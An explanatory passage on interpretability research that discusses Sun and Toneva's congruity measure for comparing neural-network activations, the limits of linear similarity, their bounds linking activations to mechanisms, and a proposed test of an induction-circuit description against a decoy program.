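Another experiment shows why congruity needs a baseline. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all words, although most of these predictions need far more than grammar. They therefore looked for types of token that scored above 0.48, and found full stops and other sentence endings, and closing brackets and quotation marks.

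### What linear similarity assumes

Under linear regression, two networks count as similar if one's activations are a rotated or stretched version of the other's. This is sensible because two networks can store the same value along different directions. But networks can encode the same value in ways that no linear map connects. If one network represents months as points on a line and another as points on a circle, regression will leave large errors even if both use the months in the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva note that a richer measure could replace the linear one.

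The linear measure can also miss differences. Sun and Toneva's formal definition combines the activations from all layers before comparing them, so two networks that compute the same values in a different order could look identical.

They prove two bounds that relate similar activations to similar mechanisms. Let D be the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two mechanisms, defined as the furthest one would have to go from any network in one set to reach the nearest network in the other. In simplified form,

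(d − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + e′

where d is the distance between the activations, and e and e′ allow for imperfect representations and for differences between the networks' outputs. L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each mechanism can differ from each other.

The lower bound means that very different activations imply different mechanisms, as long as e and L are small. The upper bound is less useful for vague descriptions. "Find the repeated name and output the other one" can be implemented in very many ways, so κ is large, and similar activations are weak evidence that two mechanisms match. At the extreme, if a researcher may use any alignment map, almost any circuit can count as an implementation of any algorithm.

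### Turning congruity into a test of a description

Sun and Toneva say that showing two networks are equivalent doesn't by itself identify their mechanism, since they can share one that nobody understands. But if one of the networks is compiled from a description, a high equivalence score would be evidence that the description also fits the other. They have not tried this with a trained language model.

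For induction, a researcher could write a RASP program with the circuit's two steps, recording the previous token and then matching and copying. A decoy program could find the position of the earlier occurrence and then read the token one step after it. Both programs give the same answers but store different intermediate values. The researcher would compile both, train variants of each, and measure their congruity with the language model on repeated sequences. The description would gain support only if its program scored clearly higher than the decoy.

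The main obstacle is that a language model's activations contain a lot of information unrelated to copying. A small compiled network can't predict all of this, so both programs might score near zero. Restricting the comparison to heads that matter for the task would help, but the result would then depend on how the researcher found those heads. The researcher would also need to confirm that the decoy scores low against variants of the induction program. If it doesn't, linear similarity can't distinguish the two algorithms, and the researcher would have to swap the intermediate values instead.
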